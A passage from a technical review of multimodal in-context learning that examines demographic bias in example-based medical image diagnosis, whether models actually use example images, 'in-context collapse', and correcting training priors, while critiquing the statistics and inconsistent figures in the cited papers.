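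The correction is useful when the model's expectation is wrong, whether it comes from the mix of examples in the prompt or from a stereotype learned in training. A null query can't distinguish either of these from a real difference in prevalence. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) shows how strong such expectations can be in newer models. Vohra told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that a medical image was attached when there was none, and described only the patient's age, sex and race.

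Claude never gave a diagnosis for a "skin mole" when the prompt didn't describe the patient, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses when the patient was a 65-year-old white man. GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of responses about the chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients. Gemini rarely gave a diagnosis. Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so his experiment can't distinguish bias from knowledge of prevalence. The direction of these differences may reflect real disease rates, but 94% can't be a realistic rate of melanoma, because most moles are benign even in high-risk groups.

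The wording also mattered. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude refused all 100 requests about the same white man, while GPT-5.4's most common diagnosis for another patient hardly changed. A null query could be just as sensitive to wording, and CALIN's correction would then depend on a choice with no medical meaning. Vohra's prompts contained no labelled examples and he did not test the model that Shen and colleagues used, so his results don't show that CALIN has this problem, but the risk is worth checking.

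Stating the patient's group in words may add to the problem. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that misleading text damaged predictions far more than swapping the image for one of the opposite class. GPT-4o-mini might therefore give the words "elderly" or "male" more weight than signs of age or sex in the image. Shen and colleagues also included the group in the uncorrected prompts, so their results don't show whether leaving it out would be a simpler way to reduce the gaps.

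### Selecting examples from every group

Another approach changes the examples rather than the model's probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines a crossed prompt with retrieval. Its method, FADS, first sorts the labelled pool into 64 clusters of similar cases and keeps the clusters in which the four combinations of two groups and two labels are about equally common. For each query, it then picks the most similar cases from each combination, so a prompt of eight examples has two from each.

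They tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a glaucoma dataset with 1,000 test images. The gaps are the differences between the most and least accurate groups, in percentage points:

| Measure | No examples | Random | Most similar | From random clusters | FADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 64.9 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 66.4 |
| Gap by sex | 5.14 | 4.14 | 3.21 | 1.81 | 3.73 |
| Gap by race | 11.33 | 5.56 | 4.15 | 3.63 | 7.09 |
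| Gap by ethnicity | 13.18 | 8.53 | 15.03 | 12.70 | 6.42 |
| Average gap | 9.88 | 6.08 | 7.46 | 6.05 | 5.75 |

FADS had the smallest average gap, but it was only 0.33 points smaller than with random examples. Its gap by race was the largest of any selection method. Its advantage came from the gap by ethnicity, where small groups make the measurement unreliable. If a group made up 4% of the test set, its accuracy would be measured on 40 images and have a standard error of about 7.5 points.

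Small groups also weaken the explanation that Li and colleagues give for the gaps. They found that attributes with more unequal group sizes in the prompt had larger accuracy gaps (r = 0.67), and concluded that imbalance in the examples causes unfairness. But a group that is rare in the pool is usually rare in the test set too, so its measured accuracy varies more by chance. This widens the gap between the best and worst groups even if the examples have no effect.

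The paper's numbers also conflict. FADS has a race gap of 7.09 points in the first comparison but 4.15 in a second comparison with eight examples. The second set of FADS results is identical to the first comparison's results for selecting the most similar examples. In another test, the zero-shot race gap fell from 34.9 to 23.3 points when the pool of examples doubled. A zero-shot prompt uses no examples, so something other than the pool must have changed. These results don't establish that FADS is fairer than random selection.

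Accuracy gaps would also not show the problem in this section's first table, where both groups had 81% accuracy but very different rates of missed cancers. A fair test of FADS would report missed cases and false positives for each group.

### Prevalence and shortcuts in trained classifiers

Research on trained classifiers makes this separation more carefully. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared patient groups across 133 classifiers and more than 700,000 images. None of the 117 chest X-ray models showed a significant race difference in AUROC at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But at a shared decision threshold, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false positives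 per 100 X-rays without the finding.

The models therefore ranked images about equally well in each group, but a single threshold did not work equally well for all groups. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model. Measuring ranking and threshold separately would also clarify results from prompts. Xu and colleagues recorded only yes-or-no answers, so they could not tell whether the examples changed GPT-4o's ranking of lesions or its threshold.

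Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, connect group thresholds with spurious correlations. Their shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a pneumothorax. In the training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of patients without a pneumothorax. An ordinary classifier therefore learns a different disease rate for patients with a drain than for those without. To counter this, they apply the earlier reweighting by label rates to each group separately, with the same target rate for both.

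A trained network had an AUROC of 0.23 on X-rays that reversed the usual pairing, so that the sick patients had no drain and the healthy ones did. It usually ranked the healthy patients as sicker. Recalibrating each group separately on validation data raised the AUROC to 0.73, which shows that the network had kept useful information about the disease, although the drain dominated its predictions. Recalibration also lowered the AUROC from nearly 1.00 to 0.73 on X-rays that followed the usual pairing, where relying on the drain had inflated the score.

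Prompts are a close parallel, since group rates in the examples could also shift the model's predicted odds without destroying the information it extracts from the image. But Kina and Petersen needed hundreds of labelled validation images and had to know which patients had a drain. They also studied trained classifiers, so their result doesn't show that a prompt's effect on a multimodal model is equally easy to undo.

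Equalising disease rates makes more sense between patients with and without a drain, which is a consequence of treatment, than between age groups, because age can affect the risk of disease. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (2026) found, using data other than medical images, that aligning two groups without regard to their labels made predictions strongly overconfident for the group with the lower rate. When rates changed differently in each group after training, calibration gaps grew with every method the study tried. A prompt that matches a hospital's patients today could likewise become misleading if rates later change differently across groups.

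### Choosing the rates for a prompt

Xu and colleagues advise matching the label rates in the prompt to those of the expected patients, both overall and within each group. FADS makes the rates equal. The two policies agree only if the disease affects half the patients in every group. Matching makes sense when the local rates are known and differ for medical reasons, while equal rates are safer when the difference comes from how the examples were collected.

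Short prompts make it difficult to match each patient group's disease rate. With four examples per group, the possible rates are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, so a prompt of eight can't represent rates of 10% and 30%. Representing those rates would take ten examples per group, with one positive case in the first group and three in the second. A user with access to the model's label probabilities could include equal numbers of each label from both groups and adjust the probabilities for the known rates afterwards, but no one has run a controlled test of this with multimodal models.

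*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes that prevalence matters when recalibrating probabilities, setting the decision rule and measuring performance. Measuring performance requires enough diseased patients in every group. Xu and colleagues had about 12 malignant lesions among the queries for each skin-tone group. With 12 lesions, an observed miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, compared with about 9 points with 100 lesions.

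## What models take from the examples, and why more can harm

The experiments on disease rates show that the labels in a prompt affect the answer, but they don't show whether the example images do. A tissue patch labelled "tumour" can show a model the answer format, the words used as labels, and how a label relates to what the patch looks like. The model can learn the first two from the text alone. It needs the example images to learn the third, which is the only one that can teach it to recognise a class it doesn't already know.

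*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls learning such a link "task learning". In "task recognition", by contrast, the examples only show the model which familiar task to perform. Researchers still disagree about whether current models learn from visual evidence in the examples, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*.

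### Removing or swapping the example images

The simplest way to test whether a model uses the example images is to remove them. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues either removed the images or replaced them with random ones from the same dataset. They tested IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion parameters, with 16 random examples per prompt. When the task was to answer questions about pictures, accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Changing the text lowered accuracy more, by 3.5 points on average when the example questions were removed and by 9.5 points when random questions replaced them.

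They conclude that text drives in-context learning, but their other results are more mixed. When IDEFICS classified images, labels without images raised accuracy only 0.47 points above the zero-shot level. For captions, the text alone raised the score by 31 points and the images added another 20. Without its image, a label of one or two words conveys little, but a question with its answer still shows most of the task.

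In classification, the examples probably helped IDEFICS mainly by showing that the task was to name the object, since the prompts had no instructions. Even the benefit of images doesn't show that the model learned what the classes look like, because in two of the datasets 16 random examples rarely include the query's class. They include it about 15% of the time in the dataset with 100 classes and 1.6% of the time in the one with 1,000.

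With retrieved examples, IDEFICS, an early model, classified images no better than a similarity-weighted vote among the examples' labels. Martvel and colleagues later found that some newer models beat such a vote on wound photographs. IDEFICS also tended to copy the last example. Excluding yes/no answers, it repeated that example's answer for 12% of questions about pictures. When captioning, it repeated the last example's caption 24% of the time with four examples and 4% with 32.

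*What do vision-language models see in the context?* extended the test to seven open models that wrote captions. Most did about as well when black images replaced the example images, and both versions of InstructBLIP improved on two of the three datasets. Removing the example images helped the LLaVA models but sharply lowered the score of the base version of Idefics2, probably because that model had been trained on sequences in which images and text alternate.

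The study retrieved examples by their similarity to the query image, which weakens its conclusion that the models relied on text. If the query shows dogs on a beach, the retrieved captions probably mention dogs and beaches. The retrieval encoder has already compared the images, so the example images add little to the captions.

Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide whether a model uses the example images because it can answer without them. They built TrueMICL, a set of seven tasks that require those images. In one, the model has to work out from the examples what calculation to do with the two numbers on a clock face. In another, it has to learn invented names for film characters whose pictures date from after its training. The table compares TrueMICL with the ordinary benchmark VQAv2, using four examples where there are any. The accuracies are in per cent:

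| Model | VQAv2, no examples | VQAv2, text only | VQAv2, text and images | TrueMICL, no examples | TrueMICL, text only | TrueMICL, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 62.9 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 63.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 |

On VQAv2, including the example images raised scores by 0.4 to 2.2 points over text alone. On TrueMICL, it raised them by 37 points for Qwen2-VL and 13 to 17 for the other two models. Qwen2-VL named 83.3% of the film characters correctly with the images and 24.3% without them, so it can link a new label to a new appearance. A model may seem to rely on text only because the text was enough for the task.

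### Attention to text and images

Researchers can look inside a model by adding up the attention weights that fall on images and on text. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* did this for five of its seven models and found no common pattern. LLaVA-Next-Interleave gave the example images almost no attention. LLaVA v1.5 and InstructBLIP ignored the example captions. In its middle and late layers, InstructBLIP attended mostly to the images.

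A model can attend to an image without getting anything useful from it, so attention is a poor measure of how much the model uses the image. InstructBLIP attended mostly to the images, yet its captions were no worse when the example images were black. In the models the study examined, attention patterns also stayed much the same with black images. Only a test that changes the images can show whether they matter.

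Training a model to follow instructions may also make it use examples less. After this training, Idefics2 wrote much better captions without examples, but its score with many examples was about 20 points lower on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. The trained version seemed not to use the middle of the prompt after the first layer.

Chen and colleagues tried to increase attention to images by training about 160 factors that scale the attention to each image in the first layer. The share of attention on images rose from 28% to 46.7%, and Qwen2-VL's average on TrueMICL rose from 77.7% to 83.0%. But an ordinary adapter, a small set of added weights, reached 80.2% after training on the same examples, so about half of the gain may come from training on the tasks rather than from the extra attention to images. *Watch and Learn* (2026) also reports that models attend more to the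 text of examples than to their images, and learn less from visual examples than from textual ones.

### Building a task mapping and applying it

Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, divide in-context learning into two steps. The model first works out from the examples how questions lead to answers, which they call constructing a task mapping. It then has to transfer the mapping by applying it to the query.

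Their test uses pictures in which one object has an unusual shape and another has an unusual colour. Only the examples show whether the answer should be the odd shape or the odd colour. A model that reads the picture perfectly but has no examples can therefore only guess between the two, and would score about 50%. The researchers also wrote out the same problems in words. The accuracies are in per cent:

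| Model | Words, no examples | Words, 4 examples | Pictures, no examples | Pictures, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

With four examples, every model did worse on pictures than on words, by 4 to 25 points. Sometimes the model used the wrong feature, such as naming the odd shape when the examples called for the odd colour. Other times it used the right feature but named the wrong object. Both errors were more common with pictures, though the second could simply come from misreading the picture.

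To trace the first step, Wang and Li measured the attention from each example's label to the object that justified it. This attention peaked in the middle layers, whether or not the final answer was right. They then made the attention over image tokens uniform, so that the model could not focus on any one object. With four examples, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 45.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.9% to 50.6% for Gemma-3-12B. (The first baseline differs from the 63.6% in the table, probably because the queries were different.)

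Both scores ended up near the level without examples, as expected if the models could still process the query but could no longer identify which feature mattered. Gemma-3-27B fell to zero, however, so the intervention must have damaged more than the mapping in that model.

For the second step, they measured the attention from the last token of the query to the example labels and the objects behind them. This attention was close to zero in the middle layers and rose only in the late ones, after the labels' own attention had spread out again. They found the same sequence in 50 questions about more realistic images, where they had marked the relevant regions by hand. They conclude that models build the mapping but fail to apply it when answering.

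The timing alone doesn't prove this. Each layer adds to a token's internal state instead of replacing it, so a label's state can still hold information from the middle layers after its attention has moved elsewhere. Reading the labels late could therefore be a normal way to use them. The late attention to relevant regions was stronger when the answer was right, which is better evidence, though easier pictures could also produce that difference.

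Wang and Li also doubled the query's late attention to the image regions that the example labels had attended to most. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by 0.9 for both Gemma models and not at all for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. One point is about three of the 290 queries. If failed transfer causes most of the gap between words and pictures, this change closes very little of it.

### When correct examples lower accuracy

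Rostami describes a more serious failure, "in-context collapse", in which correct examples destroy an ability the model already had. In the case described earlier, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on four classes of photograph fell from 94% to 38% with 64 matched examples, although its answers were still valid class names.

The first example caused most of the drop, cutting accuracy to 43%. Accuracy recovered to 61% with two examples but was 44% with 16. The cause therefore can't be that the prompt was too long for the model to handle.

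Rostami attributes the loss to copying and measures it with the copy rate, the share of answers that repeat the label of the last example. With one example, the copy rate was 83%, which accounts for almost the whole drop. The example has the same class as the query a quarter of the time, so at most 25% of the answers were correct copies and at least 58% were wrong copies. At most 42% of the answers could therefore be correct, which is close to the measured 43%.

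Copying the last label explains less of the error in longer prompts. Answers to these prompts matched the last label about 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. With 16 examples, 56% of the answers were wrong, so many errors probably had another source, such as copying from earlier examples.

A prompt with one example contains only one label, which may itself hurt performance. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found that text-only models treat the words in the label positions as the complete list of possible answers. When all the examples had the same label, accuracy fell to 12% or less in six models on four tasks. Always giving one valid label would score 50% on a balanced two-class test, so the repeated label was presumably wrong for the queries tested. In Llama-3.2-1B, the internal states indicated the right answer before the model overrode it. The drop in Qwen2-VL-2B's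 performance when the first example is added fits this explanation, but Liu did not test images.

According to Rostami, the collapse is strongest where examples have to override what a model already knows. With 16 examples, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 70% to 62%. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of ScienceQA rose from 18% to 29%, probably because the examples showed the answer format. But in the photograph task, the examples had correct labels that agreed with what the model knew, so there was nothing to override. A simpler explanation is that the model copied from the examples instead of reading the query, and that on ScienceQA, seeing the format helped more than copying hurt.

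### Surviving the examples and learning from them

A model can avoid the collapse without learning anything from the examples. Rostami therefore measures the two abilities separately:

survival = accuracy with the most examples − zero-shot accuracy, using natural class names,

learning = accuracy with the most examples − zero-shot accuracy, using invented names.

Rostami calls the first quantity robustness, but it concerns extra examples rather than a distribution shift. The tests used photographs, pictures of clothing and computer-generated shapes with random colours, sizes and positions. A model can learn the invented names only from the prompt.

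Another control is to shuffle the labels among the examples. If accuracy stays the same, the model is not using the link between image and label. Qwen2-VL-2B scored nearly the same with shuffled labels as with correct ones. This doesn't show what the model does instead, because either relying on prior knowledge or copying the last label would give the same result.

The results for photographs are in per cent, where guessing gives 25%. The largest prompts had 16 examples for the two Qwen2-VL models, four for LLaVA-1.5-7B and SmolVLM-500M, and eight for most others:

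| Model | Natural names, no examples | Natural names, most examples | Invented names, no examples | Invented names, most examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94 | 44 | 28 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92 | 64 | 28 | 32 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 84 | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 84 | 24 | 28 | 16 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92 | 57 | 32 | 21 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 60 | 40 | 28 | 24 |
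| SmolVLM-2B | 80 | 73 | 28 | 31 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 100 | 71 | 40 | 21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96 | 79 | 32 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 | 96 | 24 | 61 |

Rostami classes the last four models as immune to the collapse, and only Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as able to learn. The line between immune and prone models is not sharp, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 29 points and counts as immune, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 28 and counts as prone. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did much worse on clothing, however. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost nothing on the photographs. By the time of the collapse, at least 90% of the outputs from LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M were no longer valid labels, which partly explains their low scores.

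Learning took more examples than the collapse did. With invented names, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 31% with two examples, 57% with four, 72% with eight and 80% with 16. On the shapes, it scored 50% with no examples, twice the chance level, although the design intended this baseline to be at chance. With examples, it reached 98%.

Size alone does not predict the collapse, since Llama-3.2-11B lost 60 points and SmolVLM-2B lost 7. Rostami suspects the cause is the training that teaches a model how to respond to prompts. This is plausible, but the study did not vary that training, and the models differ in many other ways.

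Three of the four commercial models, Nova Lite, Nova Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, kept their accuracy on the photographs, consistent with the gains that Jiang and colleagues found in other commercial models. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 88% with no examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered. All four models learned invented names, reaching 50% to 89% accuracy with eight examples. Sonnet's drop was measured in one run of at most 40 queries. Some of its errors with natural names may have been answers that didn't match a label, because these models tend to answer at length and Rostami used a stricter one-word prompt for the invented names.

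### An adapter test for the source of the fault

To find out where learning breaks down, Rostami attached a small trainable adapter to one region of Qwen2-VL-2B at a time and kept the original weights fixed. The adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices that share an inner dimension r. With r = 8 and α = 16, it has far fewer parameters than W. The adapter trained for 150 steps on prompts with eight examples and invented names. The table gives accuracy on new queries with 16 examples and invented names, in per cent:

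| Region with the adapter | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 34 |
| Connector between vision and language | 91 | 69 |
| Early third of the language model | 96 | 64 |
| Middle third | 63 | 59 |
| Late third | 8 | 23 |
| All layers | 94 | 65 |

An adapter on the connector raised accuracy on the shapes from 39% to 91% and restored accuracy with natural names to about 99%. The late adapter was about as large as the early one, so its size does not explain its failure. Rostami concludes that the model fails where it combines visual information with the labels, not in the late layers that produce the answer. Late adapters were also the least effective in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B.

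The test shows that changing the early regions is enough to restore learning, but it doesn't show that the fault is there. An early adapter affects every later layer and could compensate for a weakness in one of them, whereas a late adapter can only work with what the earlier layers pass to it. Rostami also tried the reverse, training the same regions in a robust model to make it collapse, but the effect was weak and diffuse. The late adapter scored 8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names, possibly because it led the model to give answers outside the list.

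Wang and Li seem to disagree, since they place the main failure in the late transfer step. But they studied larger models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can learn invented names. Perhaps small models fail to build the mapping, while larger ones build it but apply it unreliably. Running both tests on the same models would test this explanation.

### A repair that carries over to other tasks

Rostami turned the adapter into a repair called CIRCA. Its main part, the "vaccine", is a single adapter on the connector and the early and middle layers. It is trained once on the shapes with invented names, then kept fixed for every other task.

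With 16 examples and invented names, the vaccine raised accuracy on photographs from 34% to 71% for Qwen2-VL-2B, from 38% to 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 22% to 36% for InternVL3-2B. On clothing, the three models reached 60%, 40% and 43% respectively. With an adapter of the same size in its late layers, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0% on the shapes and 31% on photographs, but its accuracy on clothing rose from 18% to 37%.

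These transfer results all use invented names. They show that the repaired models had learned to use examples, but they don't show whether Qwen2-VL-2B would keep its original 94% on photographs when the names are natural. That matters more to a user whose labels are ordinary words.

CIRCA's two other parts need no training. A gate stops adding examples when the copy rate gets too high. An injection step computes how the examples change the model's internal state and adds that change directly, without the examples in the prompt. On photographs with invented names, accuracy was 21% with the gate and 29% with the injection step, no better than guessing. This was an unfair test of the gate, which can only prevent harm. With natural names, a gate that left out all the examples would have kept Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at 94%.

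### How these failures would interact with the shifts

A model that relies on text should be less affected by a domain shift in the images. If it ignores the example images, it makes no difference whether the slides come from hospital A or hospital B. In the closest test, Bertini Baldassini and colleagues replaced the original images with random ones, and scores on questions about pictures fell by at most 1.5 points. A small loss under domain shift can therefore mean that the model never used the example images. Relying on text should also make a model more vulnerable to changes in the form of the answers, which fits what Huang and colleagues found when they swapped question datasets.

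Liu's result suggests that, under label shift, a model may stop giving any label that is missing from the examples. This would be a more extreme effect than the majority label bias already measured on medical images. The result comes from text, so extending it to multimodal models is an inference. The effect would matter most for rare diseases, which are usually absent from prompts with only a few randomly chosen examples.

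Copying would worsen a spurious correlation shift when the examples most like the query have the wrong label. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found that random labels hurt performance more when the example images were similar to the query than when they were chosen at random. They did not test labels that follow a misleading feature such as the stain, so the effect of reversing the pairing between feature and label remains an inference.

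Counterexamples could be less useful if models fail to transfer what they show to the query. In the task with odd shapes and colours, the examples made clear which feature counted, but the models did not always apply it to the query. A tumour patch from hospital B might likewise show that the stain is irrelevant without changing how the model classifies the next patch. Wang and Li did not test misleading correlations, so this link is also an inference.

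The collapse occurs without any shift, and Rostami did not test whether a shift makes it worse. Copying could also explain why Gemini became less accurate when Zhou and colleagues gave it one example from another domain, but no one has measured its copy rate in that experiment. Measuring it requires only the model's written answers and the labels in the prompt. If the classes are balanced and the examples are random, a copy rate far above one divided by the number of classes suggests copying.

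## Using examples to correct associations learned in training

A misleading association can come from a model's training as well as from its prompt. When asked to count the legs of a peacock shown with three, a multimodal model often answers "two", because the peacocks in its training data had two. This expectation, called a training prior, is strong enough to override what the image shows. Examples in the prompt might correct such errors instead of causing them. GPT-4V's tendency to label normal lymph-node patches as tumours, which similar examples reduced, may also come from a training prior.

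### Counting what is there

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) measured such expectations in *Vision Language Models are Biased* by editing pictures of familiar things and asking five commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the changed parts. The models made no mistakes on a sample of unedited pictures. On animals with one extra leg, they averaged 2.1% accuracy, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the usual number.

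The vision encoder may detect the extra leg even when the full model miscounts. A linear probe fitted to the encoder features of LLaVA-OneVision distinguished five-legged mammals from four-legged ones with 95.3% accuracy. The full model scored 49.7% because it almost always answered "four". The probe's accuracy may overstate how well the features capture leg count, since the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing and the probe might have detected traces of it.

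Newer models have the same weakness. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 97.5% on the altered images. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number of parts. They gave it more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%).

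Instructions helped only a little. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered and telling them to count only what was visible raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

Vo and colleagues also put images of altered animals in the prompt as examples. They report that this did not help, and that some reasoning models produced text questioning whether the labels were right. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, a study from October 2026, attributes this failure to using too few examples, with too little variety in their labels.

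### Examples as evidence about how to answer

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* treats the model as having several ways of reaching an answer. It can recognise the peacock and recall how many legs peacocks have, or it can find the legs and count them. With s for a way of answering and D for the examples, the probability of an answer A is

p(A | query, D) = Σ_s p(A | query, s) · p(s | query, D).

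The first factor is the probability that a given way of answering produces A. The second is the weight the model gives to that way of answering, and the examples can change this weight.

Suppose recall gives the usual number 95% of the time and the correct number for an altered animal 5% of the time, while counting is right 80% of the time on any animal. If the model starts with a weight of 90% on recall, it answers "three" for the three-legged peacock with probability 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, one example of an altered animal with its correct label multiplies the odds of counting by 80 ÷ 5 = 16. The weight on counting rises from 10% to 64%, and the probability of "three" rises to 53%. An example of an ordinary animal would slightly lower the odds of counting, because recall predicts its label better.

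Under this model, even unlimited examples can't raise accuracy on altered animals above 80%, the accuracy of counting. A complete switch to counting would also lower accuracy on ordinary animals from 93.5% to 80%, because recall is more accurate for them.

### Five tasks with ordinary and altered images

The dataset has five tasks, each based on a familiar expectation: the number of an animal's legs, the colour of an animal, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. The altered images include a pink raven and a diamond-shaped stop sign. Google's Gemini also generated or redrew the ordinary images so that the altered ones would not stand out by their style. Two annotators, working independently, had to agree on the intended answer. They accepted 510 of 936 altered candidates, and the final set also has 650 ordinary images.

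Each prompt contained 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples of the same task. The researchers balanced the labels and, where possible, the numbers of ordinary and altered images. They averaged the results for each prompt length over ten different sets of examples.

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model, gained 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version, with 32 billion parameters, gained 15.1 points on altered images and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy on ordinary images should have improved too. For the 32B model it had room to, since it started at 86.9%. The changes by task, in percentage points, were as follows:

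| Task | 8B, altered | 8B, ordinary | 32B, altered | 32B, ordinary | 235B, altered | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | 8.6 | 0.0 | 32.6 | −7.0 | 29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.3 | −3.8 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| Shape | 4.8 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | 0.5 | 21.0 | −0.5 | 39.8 | 3.0 |
| Relative position | −3.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | −0.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |

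The 8B model gained less on altered images and did worse on two tasks. The losses of 6 to 7 points on ordinary animals are consistent with a switch from recall to imperfect counting. For the 32B model, however, this loss is inconsistent with other figures in the paper. Its overall counting accuracy rose from 33.0% to 53.7%, and its accuracy on altered animals rose from 4.2% to 35.8%. With 90 ordinary and 110 altered images, these figures imply that its accuracy on ordinary animals rose from about 68% to 76%.

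The size of the gains is also uncertain. For colour, the appendix gives the 32B model a gain of 26.7 points on altered images, not 15.3. Performance on these images improves in both versions, so the improvement is more certain than its size.

There is a bigger discrepancy in the comparison of five model families, where the paper reports overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points with 16 examples. The last column below recalculates them from the paper's results by task, weighted by the number of images:

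| Model | Legs | Colour | Shape | Direction | Position | Overall, reported | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 20.7 | 11.5 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 34.4 | 9.6 | 5.8 | 10.3 | −0.8 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.6 | 13.4 | 16.7 | 44.5 | 6.5 | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.2 | −1.2 | 15.5 | 2.3 |

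The reported average gains for InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL are larger than their gains on any single task, so the averages must be wrong if the task results are right. In that case, three of the five model families still show large gains. InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL hardly improved at counting legs, where they scored about 31% with 16 examples.

Some small models lost abilities they already had. On plain drawings of circles, 16 examples cut Qwen3.5 4B's counting accuracy from 95.0% to 23.3%, similar to the collapse Rostami describes. The researchers suggest that prompts of over 100,000 tokens may be the cause. That seems doubtful, because they also state that Qwen3-VL turns each image into 256 tokens, so 32 examples would take about 8,200 image tokens.

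### Whether the model looks or only adjusts its guesses

The image totals imply 40 images per label in each task, so the balanced prompts have the same label mix as the queries. In both, animals with one, three and five legs are each as common as animals with two or four. A model could learn from the prompt labels that unusual numbers are likely in the task and give them more readily. Like a switch to counting, this would help on altered images and could hurt on ordinary ones.

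Prompts with other contents help to separate the two explanations. These are Qwen3-VL 32B's results for counting animal legs:

| The 16 examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Animals, with the number of legs | 54.4 |
| Abstract shapes, with their number | 43.5 |
| Animals, without the text of the question | 38.9 |
| Animals, with their colour | 34.6 |
| Blank images in place of the animals | 28.4 |
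| Traffic signs, with their shape | 25.2 |
| Abstract shapes, with their colour | 20.2 |

Blank images lowered accuracy, which suggests that seeing unusual labels is not enough to correct a learned association. But blank images are an imperfect control, because a blank picture labelled "three legs" may confuse a model. Prompts with an unbalanced label mix would be a more direct test, but the paper reports none.

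Examples of counting abstract shapes produced about half of the full gain. Because they contain no animals, they can only show that the task is to count, not that an animal may have an unusual number of legs. These examples also helped despite a wide domain shift.

The researchers next looked at which parts of the query image the model used. They decoded the image tokens into words and sorted them into "prior cues", such as "peacock", and "grounding cues", such as "leg". With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B attended less to the prior cues and more to the grounding cues. Attention is a poor guide to what a model uses, so the researchers also blocked the tokens while the model generated its answer.

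Without any examples, blocking the prior cues raised accuracy at counting legs from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. For colour, blocking the prior cues gave slightly higher accuracy than providing 16 examples (95.3% compared with 92.2%). Recognising the animal was therefore part of the problem. With 16 examples in the prompt, blocking the grounding cues cut counting accuracy from 54.4% to 24.3%. A model that had only learned which labels to expect would have lost much less, so the benefit of the examples depended on evidence in the query image.

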